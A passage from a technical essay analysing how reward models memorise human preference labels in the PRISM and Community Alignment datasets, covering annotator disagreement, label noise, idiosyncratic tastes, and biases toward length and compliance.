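| 1 | – | up to 1 | 0.5 | up to 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10–0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7–3 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
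| 10 | 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The calculation is slightly simplified, because each of the 25 training runs also leaves out about a fifth of the other users. Allowing for this raises the CMs in the three-to-one case to about 0.31 for the dissenter and 0.10 for the majority. The calculation also assumes that the models fit the repeated pairs perfectly and learn nothing about them from the rest of the data.

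Low TM on divided pairs is therefore unavoidable when several people judge the same texts, because a model can't fit contradictory labels for the same pair. This doesn't show that reward models tend not to memorise ambiguous preferences. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so this limit doesn't prevent a model from memorising the labels of their ambiguous pairs.

How developers combine labels matters for the same reason. If they train on each annotator's label separately, TM for a pair with a three-to-one split can't exceed 0.75 for the majority. If they first take the majority vote, as is common, they remove the contradiction from the data, so the model can push the probability of A towards 1.

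### The pairs that only one person judged

The arithmetic explains the slopes for TM and TG, but not for CM. Among pairs judged by ten users, the average CM is 0 when they all agree and about 0.06 when they split evenly. CM should therefore rise slightly with entropy, but Verhoeven and colleagues found that it fell.

A likely reason is how *What do Reward Models Memorize?* treated the pairs that only one person judged. Agreement can't be measured for these pairs, and the paper does not state which values they received in the regression. The formulas give a single user's choice an entropy of 0 and a margin of 1, the same as a unanimous vote.

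If the researchers coded the pairs this way, their regression mostly compared pairs judged by one person with pairs judged by many. The pairs with one judge would count as perfectly agreed and could have a CM of up to 0.5, while the others would have higher entropy and a CM of around 0.05. CM would then fall steeply with entropy even if ambiguity had no effect on it.

It is also unclear how many pairs have real agreement data. Verhoeven and colleagues say that users received a ready-made opening prompt in about 2% of cases. In the full Community Alignment dataset, however, the 2,582 repeated sets must account for at least 25,820 of the 233,319 choices, or 11%. The share could be lower in the English-language part that they used, but 2% is hard to reconcile with their own results.

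For TM, the two agreement measures together have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.83, probably in standard deviations. SHAP values average about zero over a dataset, so the positive and negative ones balance. If the measures were constant on 98% of pairs, the other 2% would have to supply half of the total absolute effect. Each of those pairs would then need an effect of about 0.83/(2 × 0.02) = 21 standard deviations, which is impossible in practice. Opening turns make up 39% of all turns in the data used. If every opening prompt were shared, the required effect would be a believable 1.1 standard deviations. Either the repeated pairs are far more common than 2%, or the other pairs have values that vary for some other reason.

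Repeating the regression on only the pairs that several users judged, and comparing pairs with the same number of judges, would settle how ambiguity relates to CM. Until then, the slope for CM is weak evidence in either direction.

### Controversial topics in PRISM

PRISM offers a rougher test without this problem, since only one person judged each set of responses. PRISM asked users to hold some conversations about controversial topics, some about values, and the rest about anything they liked. People presumably disagree more about the responses in the controversial conversations, which supply 30% of the pairs.

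In the regression by Verhoeven and colleagues, the slopes for a conversation being controversial were −0.07 for TM, −0.02 for TG and −0.05 for CM. These effects are tiny, but they have the same signs as the effects of entropy in Community Alignment.

The researchers also looked for patterns without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a small number of active features, on the difference between a language model's internal representations of the two responses. They simultaneously trained it to predict which of four regions of the memorisation map the pair came from. A language model then described each feature. In PRISM, pairs with middling TM and TG tended to involve politically charged topics, where the better answer depends on the user's views.

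The descriptions are not very reliable. One feature linked to this region, "gives detailed factual background on conflict", correlated at only 0.22 with a language model's judgment of whether the description fitted. Verhoeven and colleagues call the results tentative.

If these pairs do have a middling TM, opposite labels on similar texts could be the reason, although the models never received identical texts with opposite labels. Two users might ask about abortion in different words, get similar pairs of answers and choose opposite sides. Learning one user's preference would then make the other's harder to fit. The model could still memorise both by using the differences in wording, but that would take more training than learning two preferences that agree.

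### Preference strength and soft labels

Developers worried about bad labels before anyone measured memorisation in reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the 2024 study that tracked overfitting from one epoch to the next, introduced an influential method for finding such labels. Its team trained ten reward models on the same preferences and defined a pair's preference strength as the average gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A strongly negative value means the models consistently favour the response the annotator rejected.

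The team treated pairs with clearly negative values as probably mislabelled and pairs near zero as ambiguous. Training on the weakest fifth of the pairs made reward models worse on validation data, but reversing the labels made those pairs useful.

Negative preference strength identifies labels that most annotators would not have chosen, whether or not they are errors. Suppose that a quarter of annotators prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. A reward model will learn to favour long answers, and the minority's sincere choices will have negative preference strength. Reversing those labels will also improve accuracy on the validation pairs, because annotators who prefer long answers labelled three-quarters of those pairs. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the reversed labels were mistakes.

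Preference strength can also miss label errors if the ten models trained on the pairs they score, because a memorised misclick then looks like a clear preference. It is most reliable when the models never trained on the pair, and it is then much the same as TG, but expressed in score gaps instead of probabilities.

One gentler remedy is a soft label, which tells the model to be less than certain. If s is the target probability, the loss becomes

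−s log P − (1 − s) log(1 − P).

This loss is lowest when P = s. With s = 0.9, the best score gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and training narrows the gap if it grows wider than that. With an ordinary label, s = 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

With s = 0.75, the loss is identical to the average loss on the four users who split three to one. A soft label can therefore replace the missing judgments on a pair that only one person saw. It also limits memorisation in the same way, since a model that fits it exactly has a TM of 0.75. Choosing s is difficult because it requires knowing how other people would vote on each pair, which is what the reward model is meant to predict.

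### Random mistakes and close calls

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat label errors and uncertain choices as two separate kinds of noise. In the first, each label is reversed with a fixed probability ε, whatever the pair. In the second, the annotator picks the better response with probability

σ((r*(y⁺) − r*(y⁻))/ω),

where r* is the true reward and ω controls how uncertain people are. With ω = 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and larger values bring the choices closer to guesses.

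Noise in annotators' choices mostly affects close pairs. With ω = 1, annotators pick the worse response 45% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only 2% of the time if they differ by 4. Random reversals at a rate of 10% affect both pairs equally. If models that have not trained on a pair recover the true rewards, a reversed label on the pair with the larger difference has a TG of 0.02 and a CM of at most 0.98. A label favouring the worse response in the close pair has a TG of 0.45 and a CM of at most 0.55. The extreme bottom right corner of a memorisation map is therefore the place to look for outright mistakes, provided that the held-out models are accurate.

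Im and Li prove how much noise preference training can withstand in a simplified setting. Examples fall into two clusters, with one response preferred throughout the first cluster and the other throughout the second. If N is the number of examples and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, training tolerates any error rate up to

1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N)).

Below this limit, if the clusters are far enough apart, the bound on the model's error on new examples stays close to zero and doesn't depend on ε. The O notation omits a constant. If we set it to 1 just for illustration, then with 10,000 examples, up to 41% of labels can be reversed when γ = 1, but only 17% when γ = 0.2. With 100,000 examples, the limit for γ = 0.2 rises to 38%.

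Tolerance this high is possible because the labels work rather like votes on a general rule. If 400 of 1,000 are wrong, the right rule still leads by 200 votes, and the standard deviation of that lead is only about 31. At an error rate of exactly one half there is no lead, and the model can do no better than guess.

The researchers checked their assumptions on sets of statements describing different personas, and found that the internal representations of an eight-billion-parameter language model formed tight clusters. They also trained that model with DPO and two related methods at different noise levels, and found that test accuracy declined differently depending on how the data were distributed. Chat preferences are a much harder case, because the same response can be better for one user and worse for another, and better and worse responses don't separate into two clusters.

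The theorem also applies only to fairly short training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. By then a model has mostly learned the rule that most labels follow and has not yet memorised the reversed labels, so both TM and TG are low for those pairs. Im and Li measured test accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the reversed labels a model later memorises.

### How many memorised pairs could be mistakes

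CM can exceed 0.5 only if TG is below 0.5, so heavily memorised pairs are mainly ones that models rank wrongly when not trained on them. Such models rank about 37% of PRISM pairs wrongly, if the reported accuracy of 63% refers to held-out pairs. Some of these pairs could be label errors.

Suppose that annotators recorded the wrong response at random on a share ε of pairs, and that held-out models agree with the intended preference on a share a. The models match the recorded label when they are right about a correct label or wrong about a reversed one, so

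(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = 0.63.

With ε = 0.10, a is 0.66. Reversed labels on pairs that the models would otherwise have ranked correctly then make up 0.10 × 0.66 = 6.6% of the dataset, or 18% of the wrongly ranked pairs. With ε = 0.25, a is 0.76 and these reversed labels account for 51% of the wrongly ranked pairs.

Label errors can therefore account for most of the wrongly ranked pairs only if at least a quarter of all labels are wrong. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, are noisy. But "noisy" in such estimates can include any label that other judges or models disagree with, and reward models with 63% accuracy disagree with 37% of the labels in PRISM. Annotators would probably take back a much smaller share of labels on reflection. If so, most of the wrongly ranked pairs are sincere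 preferences that the models failed to predict.

Researchers could test directly whether reward models memorise errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in, say, 5% of the PRISM pairs and training the 25 models again. So few swaps should barely affect the general rules the models learn, which means TG for a swapped pair should be close to 1 minus its original value. The researchers could then compare TM for the swapped pairs with TM for unswapped pairs that have the same low TG. If TM is similar in both groups, reward models memorise mistakes as readily as sincere but unusual preferences. If TM is higher for the unswapped pairs, something in the texts must have helped the models learn what those users wanted.

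## Annotator idiosyncrasy

A reward model may fail to predict a sincere preference because few people share it. Suppose an annotator dislikes bulleted lists and picks the response without them, while most other people like lists or don't mind them. Her preference is idiosyncratic, meaning stable but uncommon. A reward model trained on other people's choices will rank many of her pairs wrongly, and may get them right only after training on her choices.

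One person's data can look unusual for reasons other than idiosyncratic taste. If most annotators in a country dislike lists, the difference is between groups, and a model can learn it from any of those annotators. A careless annotator's choices may contradict other people's, but they will also be inconsistent with one another. Someone with ordinary tastes may ask about things that nobody else asks about, such as the rules of a village cricket league, so there are few training examples on those topics.

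### Learning a taste from prompts

A standard reward model's input includes the annotator's prompt and, in later turns, the conversation so far. It doesn't include her identity, but her topics, spelling and phrasing may be enough to distinguish her from other users.

Recognising her helps only if it changes how the model compares responses. Suppose the score has three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

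The first part, a(x), depends only on the prompt, the second only on the response, and the third, c, on both. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a(x) cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. Any personal taste must therefore go into c. For example, the model might learn to penalise lists when the prompt is about sailing knots and ends with "cheers". That rule would help with this annotator's other questions about knots, but not with questions of hers that look like anyone else's.

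The conversation history may reveal the annotator's taste more directly. In later turns, it presumably includes the response she picked earlier, which gives even a model that never trained on her data an example of what she likes. If reward models use these examples, idiosyncratic preferences should have lower CM in later turns than in first turns.

### The person and the pair

Because the held-out models lack all of a user's pairs, CM mixes the effect of one pair with that of the rest. A third group of models would separate the two. Write O for the average probability of the recorded preference among models that trained on the person's other pairs but not on this one. Then

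CM = (TM − O) + (O − TG).

The first bracket is the part of CM that comes from the pair itself, and the second is the part from the person's other data. The invented numbers below show how O could distinguish cases that CM mixes together.

| Case | TG | O | TM | Part from other data | Part from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private taste, recognisable prompts | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
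| Taste shared by a recognisable group | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary taste, unusual topic | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Careless choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Training on a person's other choices helps a reward model predict a choice that reflects a stable taste, but not a careless choice, which is unrelated to the others. To estimate O, researchers could leave out one conversation at a time and keep the rest of the user's data. Leaving out single pairs would work less well in PRISM, because a user's other ratings from the same turn often reveal the missing preference.

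Verhoeven and colleagues claim that CM varies much more among one user's pairs than between users, but they give no figures. If they are right, it can't be that some users have high CM on nearly all their pairs and others on almost none. Personal taste could still contribute substantially to CM.

Suppose every user has one private taste, which matters in half of her pairs, and CM is 0.4 on those pairs and 0 on the others. All the memorisation then comes from personal tastes, yet every user has the same average CM of 0.2, so there is no variation between users. The standard deviation among each user's pairs is 0.2, and noise in the estimates for single pairs would increase this variation within users.

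### User background in PRISM

On PRISM, user background has little effect. This block of features includes age, education, work, religion, location and familiarity with language models, and its mean absolute SHAP values are 0.06 for TM, 0.09 for TG and 0.06 for CM.

This is evidence that broad groups of PRISM users don't differ much in how far models memorise their preferences. It is only weak evidence about idiosyncrasy, because two people of the same age, country and education can have quite different tastes. A background feature captures one person's taste only if hardly anyone else has that feature.

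The background feature with the largest slope for TG, +0.29, marks users who declined to give their location. It applies to 0.08% of the pairs, or about 46, which is roughly what one PRISM user contributes. In a breakdown of the respondents, 0.07% are in this category, which is one person in 1,500. The slope therefore probably describes a single user whose choices the reward models predicted unusually well.

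### The second recruitment wave

In Community Alignment, user background has the second-largest SHAP value for CM (0.19, after user margin) and the largest for TG (0.50). Most of the effect comes from users with no more than a secondary education. The next table gives the slopes for each education level, probably in standard deviations.

| Education | Share of pairs | Users from second wave | TM | TG | CM |
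|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most secondary | 22% | about 90% | −0.59 | −0.82 | +0.34 |
| Some post-secondary | 7% | about 15% | −0.22 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Post-secondary graduate | 37% | none | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Some or complete graduate degree | 33% | none | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.08 |

Country is not important for CM, although its slopes look large, at −0.19 for being in India and −0.17 for being in the United States. Every user in this part of the dataset is in one of these two countries, so only the difference between the slopes matters, and it is just 0.02.

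Verhoeven and colleagues looked for reasons the least educated group stood out. They found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics these users discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave meant to bring in more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences, and count it as an artefact of how the dataset was built.

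The hold-out design makes that conclusion doubtful. The group has about 110 users, and each training run left out only about a fifth of them, so the models still trained on roughly 90, with about 24,000 pairs. If the group had shared a recognisable pattern, the models could have learned it from those 90 and applied it to the rest, which would have raised TG. But TG was lower for this group than for any other education level, after adjusting for the other features. The models seem to have needed each person's own data, which suggests that they learned no common pattern or couldn't infer from the prompts when to apply it.

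A real difference in preferences could still produce the result. If these users often prefer simpler answers but ask much the same questions as everyone else, a model would learn the majority's preference, rank many of these users' pairs wrongly, and have to memorise the exceptions one by one. Memorising them would probably be slow, which would explain why TM is also low.

Less predictable choices would have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, took precautions against carelessness, including a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the annotators' explanations. They also paid by the hour, so annotators had little reason to rush. But the hourly rate ranged from $28 to $90 depending on education and country, so the least educated group may also have differed from the others in pay.

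The group also supplied more data per person. It makes up about 14% of the users but supplied 22% of the pairs, or roughly 280 pairs per user, compared with 160 for everyone else. Leaving out one of these users therefore removes more evidence about that person's tastes. This could raise CM even if these users' tastes were no more unusual than other people's, though it wouldn't explain why TM and TG are both low.

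The slope for TG may also overstate the gap between the groups. A yes-or-no feature that applies to a share p of the pairs and shifts TG by β standard deviations should account for β²p(1 − p) of the variance in TG. With β = −0.82 and p = 0.22, that is about 12%. Yet all the background features together explain only 3% of the variance when they are the network's only inputs. If the 3% figure is right, the gap before adjusting for other features is at most about 0.4 standard deviations, half what the slope implies.

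### Education or recruitment

The published results give some hints about whether education or recruitment matters more. Users with some post-secondary education mostly came from the first wave, but their slope for TG is still 0.31 below the graduates' slope. The few from the second wave could account for perhaps half of this gap. The rest suggests that education matters in itself, but the group has only about 50 people, so a handful of unusual users could have produced the remaining difference.

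The Community Alignment result does not appear in PRISM, where users whose education ended with secondary school supplied 14% of the pairs and have slopes of −0.06 for TM, −0.04 for TG and 0.00 for CM. If less educated people generally had preferences that reward models must memorise, the same pattern should appear in both datasets. The Community Alignment result therefore probably depends on something specific to its less educated annotators, such as how the team recruited them, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

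Researchers could help settle the matter by comparing how the two waves voted on the opening prompts that many users shared. If second-wave users consistently favour different responses, they have different preferences. If their votes are only more scattered, their choices are less predictable or their tastes more varied. If both waves vote alike, the cause is something else, perhaps the prompts users wrote themselves or the number of pairs they supplied.

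Researchers could also train reward models on the first wave alone and test them on the second. A sharp drop in TG would mean that the original models had learned something from other second-wave users after all. To separate education from recruitment, researchers would need additional highly educated people from the second wave or additional less-educated people from the first. The existing English-language data contain only about 15 less-educated people from the first wave.

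### Annotators who contradict themselves

An idiosyncratic preference has to be stable. PRISM allows a partial check of this because some annotators happened to rate nearly identical responses to nearly identical prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 such pairs of ratings, each from a single annotator. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

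They also report that the median annotator gave conflicting ratings in 56% of cases, and that the average difference was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20%. A median of 56% is possible only if a few fairly consistent annotators supplied most of the repeats, or if the calculation left out annotators with no conflicts. And if four-fifths of the differences are below 15 points, the rest would have to average about 60 for the overall average to reach 23.7. In the 44 conflicting cases where the prompt, response and writing model were all identical, the average difference was 35 points.

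One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer given without a real opinion. They put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. Four cases suggested confusion or inattention, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

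These categories rest on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have opinions about, not on evidence of what the annotators were thinking. The sample also contains only conflicting ratings, and 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. We therefore can't use the proportions to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

Users can give inconsistent ratings even when their preferences are consistent. PRISM users rated responses side by side, so the same plain greeting might score 100 next to three bad replies and 50 next to three better ones. A user could also become stricter over time and lower all her ratings without changing which responses she preferred. A better test of consistency would show people the same pair twice and count how often they reversed their choice.

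Careless rating can still produce a pattern that looks like a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average. If a similar link existed in preference data, a model could learn that certain annotators tend to be lenient, even if their individual judgments were unreliable. However, part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

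Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' consistency. This is some evidence that careless choices by less educated people don't explain the Community Alignment result, but it comes from a different task and a much smaller group of annotators.

### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model takes the user as an extra input, so its score becomes r(x, y, u), where u might be an identifier or a summary of the user's past choices. The model can then learn that one person dislikes lists without identifying her from her prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this approach assumes people have stable preferences to learn. If an annotator's choices are close to random, a personalised model has nothing useful to learn about her.

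Learning an individual annotator's taste also requires enough data from that person. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Suppose someone picks the shorter response 70% of the time, and a model has to distinguish her from people who pick it half the time. The standard error of her observed rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/19) = 0.11 with 19 comparisons and 0.06 with 67. Her rate would therefore differ from 50% by about two standard errors in PRISM and more than three in Community Alignment. The evidence would be weaker in practice because many comparisons involve responses of similar length.

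Measuring CM by leaving out whole users would make a successful personalised model appear to memorise heavily. The model would rank a person's pairs well after training on her data, but without that data it could rely only on general preferences. Leaving out one of her conversations at a time would give a different result, because the model could apply what it had learned from the others. Learning one annotator's taste is of little use to a reward model that must judge responses for strangers, but it is what developers want from an assistant that will keep serving the same person.

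## Response length, compliance and the identity of the writing model

Annotators with different tastes still share many preferences. Most people would rather have an answer than a refusal, and many prefer a full answer to a brief one. A reward model can learn tendencies like these from some annotators' pairs and apply them to everyone else's. This improves its predictions of typical choices but makes them worse when an annotator prefers a refusal or a brief answer.

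### Pairs that follow a rule and pairs that break it

Suppose a reward model has learned to score the longer of two responses 1.5 points higher, and it notices no other difference between the responses in two preference pairs. In the first pair, a user asks why the sky is blue and prefers three paragraphs to a single sentence. In the second, a user asks for the capital of Peru and prefers "Lima" to three paragraphs on the city's history. Suppose also that training on either pair moves that pair's score gap by 2 points towards the user's choice.

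| Pair | Gap without training on it | TG | Gap after training on it | TM | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky (longer response wins) | +1.5 | 0.82 | +3.5 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Lima (shorter response wins) | −1.5 | 0.18 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The Lima pair has about three times the CM of the sky pair, even though training moved both gaps equally, because the logistic function flattens out near 1. In practice the Lima gap would probably move further. The slope of the loss starts at 0.82 for the Lima pair, which is the exception, and 0.18 for the sky pair, so the initial training signal is more than four times as strong for the Lima pair.

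From the Lima pair to the sky pair, TG rises by 0.64, TM rises by 0.35 and CM falls by 0.29. If the models use a feature as a rule like this one, a regression should therefore give it a positive slope for TG, a smaller positive slope for TM and a negative slope for CM.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this pattern overgeneralisation, but it would also appear in a reward model that favoured length no more than the data justify. Suppose the longer response wins in 60% of otherwise similar pairs. A calibrated reward model would then favour it by only 0.41 points. If training on a pair still adds 2 points, the sky pair has a CM of 0.32 and the Lima pair 0.43. The Lima pair, which is the exception, still depends more on training, even though the model gives length the right weight. To show that a reward model overuses length, researchers would have to compare its probabilities on unseen pairs with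 how often the longer response wins.

### Length on PRISM and Community Alignment

On PRISM, the complexity features (which include length, sentence length and variety of words) affect TG more than twice as much as TM, as we would expect if the models had learned a rule based on them. Also consistent with such a rule, predicted CM is below average when the chosen response is much longer or more complex than the rejected one, and above average when it is much shorter or simpler. The most influential feature is the number of different words, counting "run" and "running" as one word.

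One feature in this block shows the opposite pattern, with the models doing better when the chosen response has a lower ratio of different words to total words. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect this comes from a few outliers in which the rejected response is a string of random tokens, which would have a very high ratio. But longer texts repeat words more often, so the ratio may simply be another measure of length in the regression.

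However, this effect appears only after the regression adjusts for other features, since complexity alone explains none of the variance in TG. Comparing average TG between pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won would show whether the rule matters in the raw data.

The results on Community Alignment only partly match those on PRISM. The complexity features again matter about twice as much for TG as for TM, with mean absolute SHAP values of 0.20 and 0.10, but longer responses show no general tendency to do better. The number of different words has a correlation of −0.95 with its own SHAP values for CM on PRISM, but +0.07 on Community Alignment. A complexity feature can have sizeable effects without a consistent direction if, for example, longer responses do better on some kinds of question and worse on others. Only PRISM therefore supports the finding that reward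 models learn "longer is better" as a general rule and memorise the exceptions.

People do tend to choose longer responses elsewhere, so learning some preference for length could help a reward model predict their choices. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

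### Brief answers and the sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder that linked political topics to middling TM and TG also bears on length. It works on representations from the language model that the reward models started from, and has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. In training, predicting a pair's region of the memorisation map counts as much as reconstructing the difference between its two responses. The four regions are:

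- low TM and low TG
- middling TM and TG
- high TM and low TG, where CM is highest
- high TM and high TG.

To name each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs with very high values for that feature and described the main difference between the responses. It did this five times per feature. A smaller language model then checked the descriptions against 300 pairs, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the feature's values.

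For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues report long, neutral, compliant responses where TM and TG are both high, and brief chosen responses, some only one word long, where CM is high. The length rule predicts this difference in length.

The numbers behind it are less clear, though. The main evidence is a feature described as "gives brief, non-elaborated responses", which has a weight of +0.50 for the high-CM region and −0.46 for the region where both scores are high. This feature is negative for every PRISM pair, so it acts partly as a constant that steers the classifier towards the region where both scores are high, presumably because so many pairs belong there. Its size can still carry information about brevity, but the correlation with the smaller model's judgments is only 0.41. Two other features about very short replies have weights of opposite sign for the high-CM region (+0.17 and −0.06),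 so they don't settle the question.

The researchers were adapting a method that Movva and colleagues used in 2025, and they also had difficulty reproducing the features reported in that work. Changing the language model or the autoencoder's settings didn't help. Many of the features were near-duplicates. On Community Alignment, for instance, three features all represent narrative paragraphs or continuous prose rather than lists or bullet points. The autoencoder and the regression also rely on the same estimates of TM and TG, so their agreement about length on PRISM is not independent confirmation.

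### Compliance and refusal

Compliance gives clearer results than length. The next table shows how often the two responses in a pair differ on each feature, followed by the slopes for TM, TG and CM. The slopes are probably in standard deviations. A positive slope means the value is higher when only the chosen response has the feature. Meta-commentary means remarks about the exchange itself.

| Feature | PRISM, pairs that differ | TM | TG | CM | Community Alignment, pairs that differ | TM | TG | CM |
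|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 | 11.9% | +0.06 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 | 11.7% | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Non-compliance | 1.65% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 | 0.01% | −0.68 | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 | 0.04% | −0.13 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Meta-commentary | 11.9% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 | 0.5% | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
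| Adopting the user's framing | 14.5% | −0.07 | −0.18 | +0.12 | 3.2% | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.05 |

Reward models that haven't trained on a pair tend to favour the more compliant response, and training on the pair matters more when the user preferred the less compliant one. This is the pattern of a rule, and it appears for both full and partial compliance on both datasets, although the slopes are much smaller on Community Alignment.

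Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise to compliance but must memorise refusals. The slope for refusal hardly supports the claim about refusals, since non-compliance raises predicted CM by just 0.02 on PRISM. The models rank pairs with a preferred refusal somewhat worse than other pairs, whether or not they have trained on them. Only about 960 PRISM pairs have a refusal on one side, and Community Alignment has about 14, which is far too few to estimate anything.

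The slope of 0.02 understates the effect of a preferred refusal, however. When a user prefers a refusal to a full answer, the pair also differs in compliance, which adds another 0.12 to its predicted CM. The total is +0.14, compared with −0.25 for TM and −0.42 for TG. If the refusal includes a disclaimer and the answer doesn't, the CM total reaches +0.25. These sums are rough because the network behind the slopes isn't linear. They suggest that reward models memorise preferred refusals somewhat more than average, mainly because a refusal is one of several ways to comply less. Most pairs where the preferred response complies less involve incomplete answers and caveats rather than outright refusals.

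The compliance labels, which a small language model assigned, are also unreliable. If every response had exactly one label (fully compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant), any two responses that differed in full compliance would also differ in one of the other labels. But 35.2% of PRISM pairs differ in full compliance, and at most 24.9% differ in either of the others. So in at least a tenth of all pairs, the model gave at least one response several of these labels or none. This may be why partial compliance has a larger slope for TG than full compliance, a result that makes little sense if taken literally.

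The direction of the effect is also unclear for safety violations. PRISM includes flags for responses that break a moderation policy, and Verhoeven and colleagues report that obvious violations make a pair easier to rank, with positive slopes for TM (+0.21) and TG (+0.23). If they coded this flag like their other features, the pairs are easier when the user chose the response that broke the policy. That would fit a learned preference for compliance, but the result is based on only about 330 pairs.

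### Accepting the user's framing

Many researchers worry that reward models favour sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. One sign of sycophancy is accepting a loaded premise without comment. For example, if a user asks why their lazy colleague never helps, a response might assume the colleague is lazy or ask what is going on.

In the PRISM models, TG falls when only the chosen response accepts the user's framing, with a slope of −0.18, and CM rises by 0.12. TG should rise if the models had learned that accepting the framing wins. Community Alignment shows the same directions with smaller slopes. Reward models that haven't trained on a pair thus seem to score the response that accepts the user's framing slightly lower, and to need training on the pair when the user preferred that response.

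Validating the user's feelings or views, another sign of sycophancy, has slopes of +0.09 for TG and −0.05 for CM on PRISM. The models therefore mildly favour validation and disfavour uncritical acceptance of the framing. Sycophancy has little influence on memorisation in either dataset.

### Refusals in a different dataset

Whether a preferred refusal breaks a rule depends on the reward model's training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the dialogues for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the score, comparing only responses to the same prompt.

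Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, but after training it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. It also learned to reward refusals, while its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A user's preference for a refusal would therefore often agree with this model's scores but conflict with those of the PRISM models.

After training on HH-RLHF, this reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. It had ranked 18% of all pairs wrongly both before and after training, and it had ranked the other 8% correctly before training. The pairs it still ranked wrongly correspond to low TM. Most of the features that predict these failures fit the idea of rule-breaking, because the model was more likely to fail when the chosen response had a trait it penalised or the rejected response had one it rewarded. Rule-breaking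 pairs therefore don't always have a high CM, because a model may never learn them.

The comparison doesn't show how many of the other pairs the model memorised. It went from wrong to right on 26% of pairs, but between the two measurements it had trained on about 160,800 pairs, so the improvement on any one pair may have come from training on the others. It's also unclear how many of the failures are model errors rather than labelling errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. Either many of those labels are questionable, or the two models share a bias.

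### Who wrote the response

On PRISM, the identity of the writing model has the largest SHAP value for CM, but the reward models never receive the writer's name. They can only use traces of it in the text, such as recurring phrases, layout, typical length and answer quality.

Verhoeven and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 writing models by average user rating and again by average score from the reward models. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.81 and 0.85, which means the two rankings put roughly 190 to 194 of the 210 possible pairs in the same order.

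Reward models do worse when the less favoured model wins, especially if the winner is one of the least popular models. Their performance is moderately worse if they have trained on the pair and much worse if they haven't, so CM is high. The researchers infer that reward models associate each writer's style with users' approval and memorise the cases that contradict this association.

A reward model can have this problem even if it accurately estimates how often each writer wins. Suppose users prefer model A's response to model B's 80% of the time, and the reward model can detect only which model wrote each response. TG is 0.8 when A wins and 0.2 when B wins. If training on the pair raises the probability of the preferred response to 0.95 in both cases, CM is 0.15 for A's wins and 0.75 for B's. To do better on B's wins without training on them, the reward model would have to detect what made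 B's response better in those pairs.

Wins by unpopular models therefore help distinguish scoring based on style from scoring based on quality. The steep fall in TG on PRISM suggests that the reward models rely heavily on style. But if many of those wins reflect careless clicks or unusual tastes, TG would be low for any reward model, however accurately it scored content.

### Two responses from the same model

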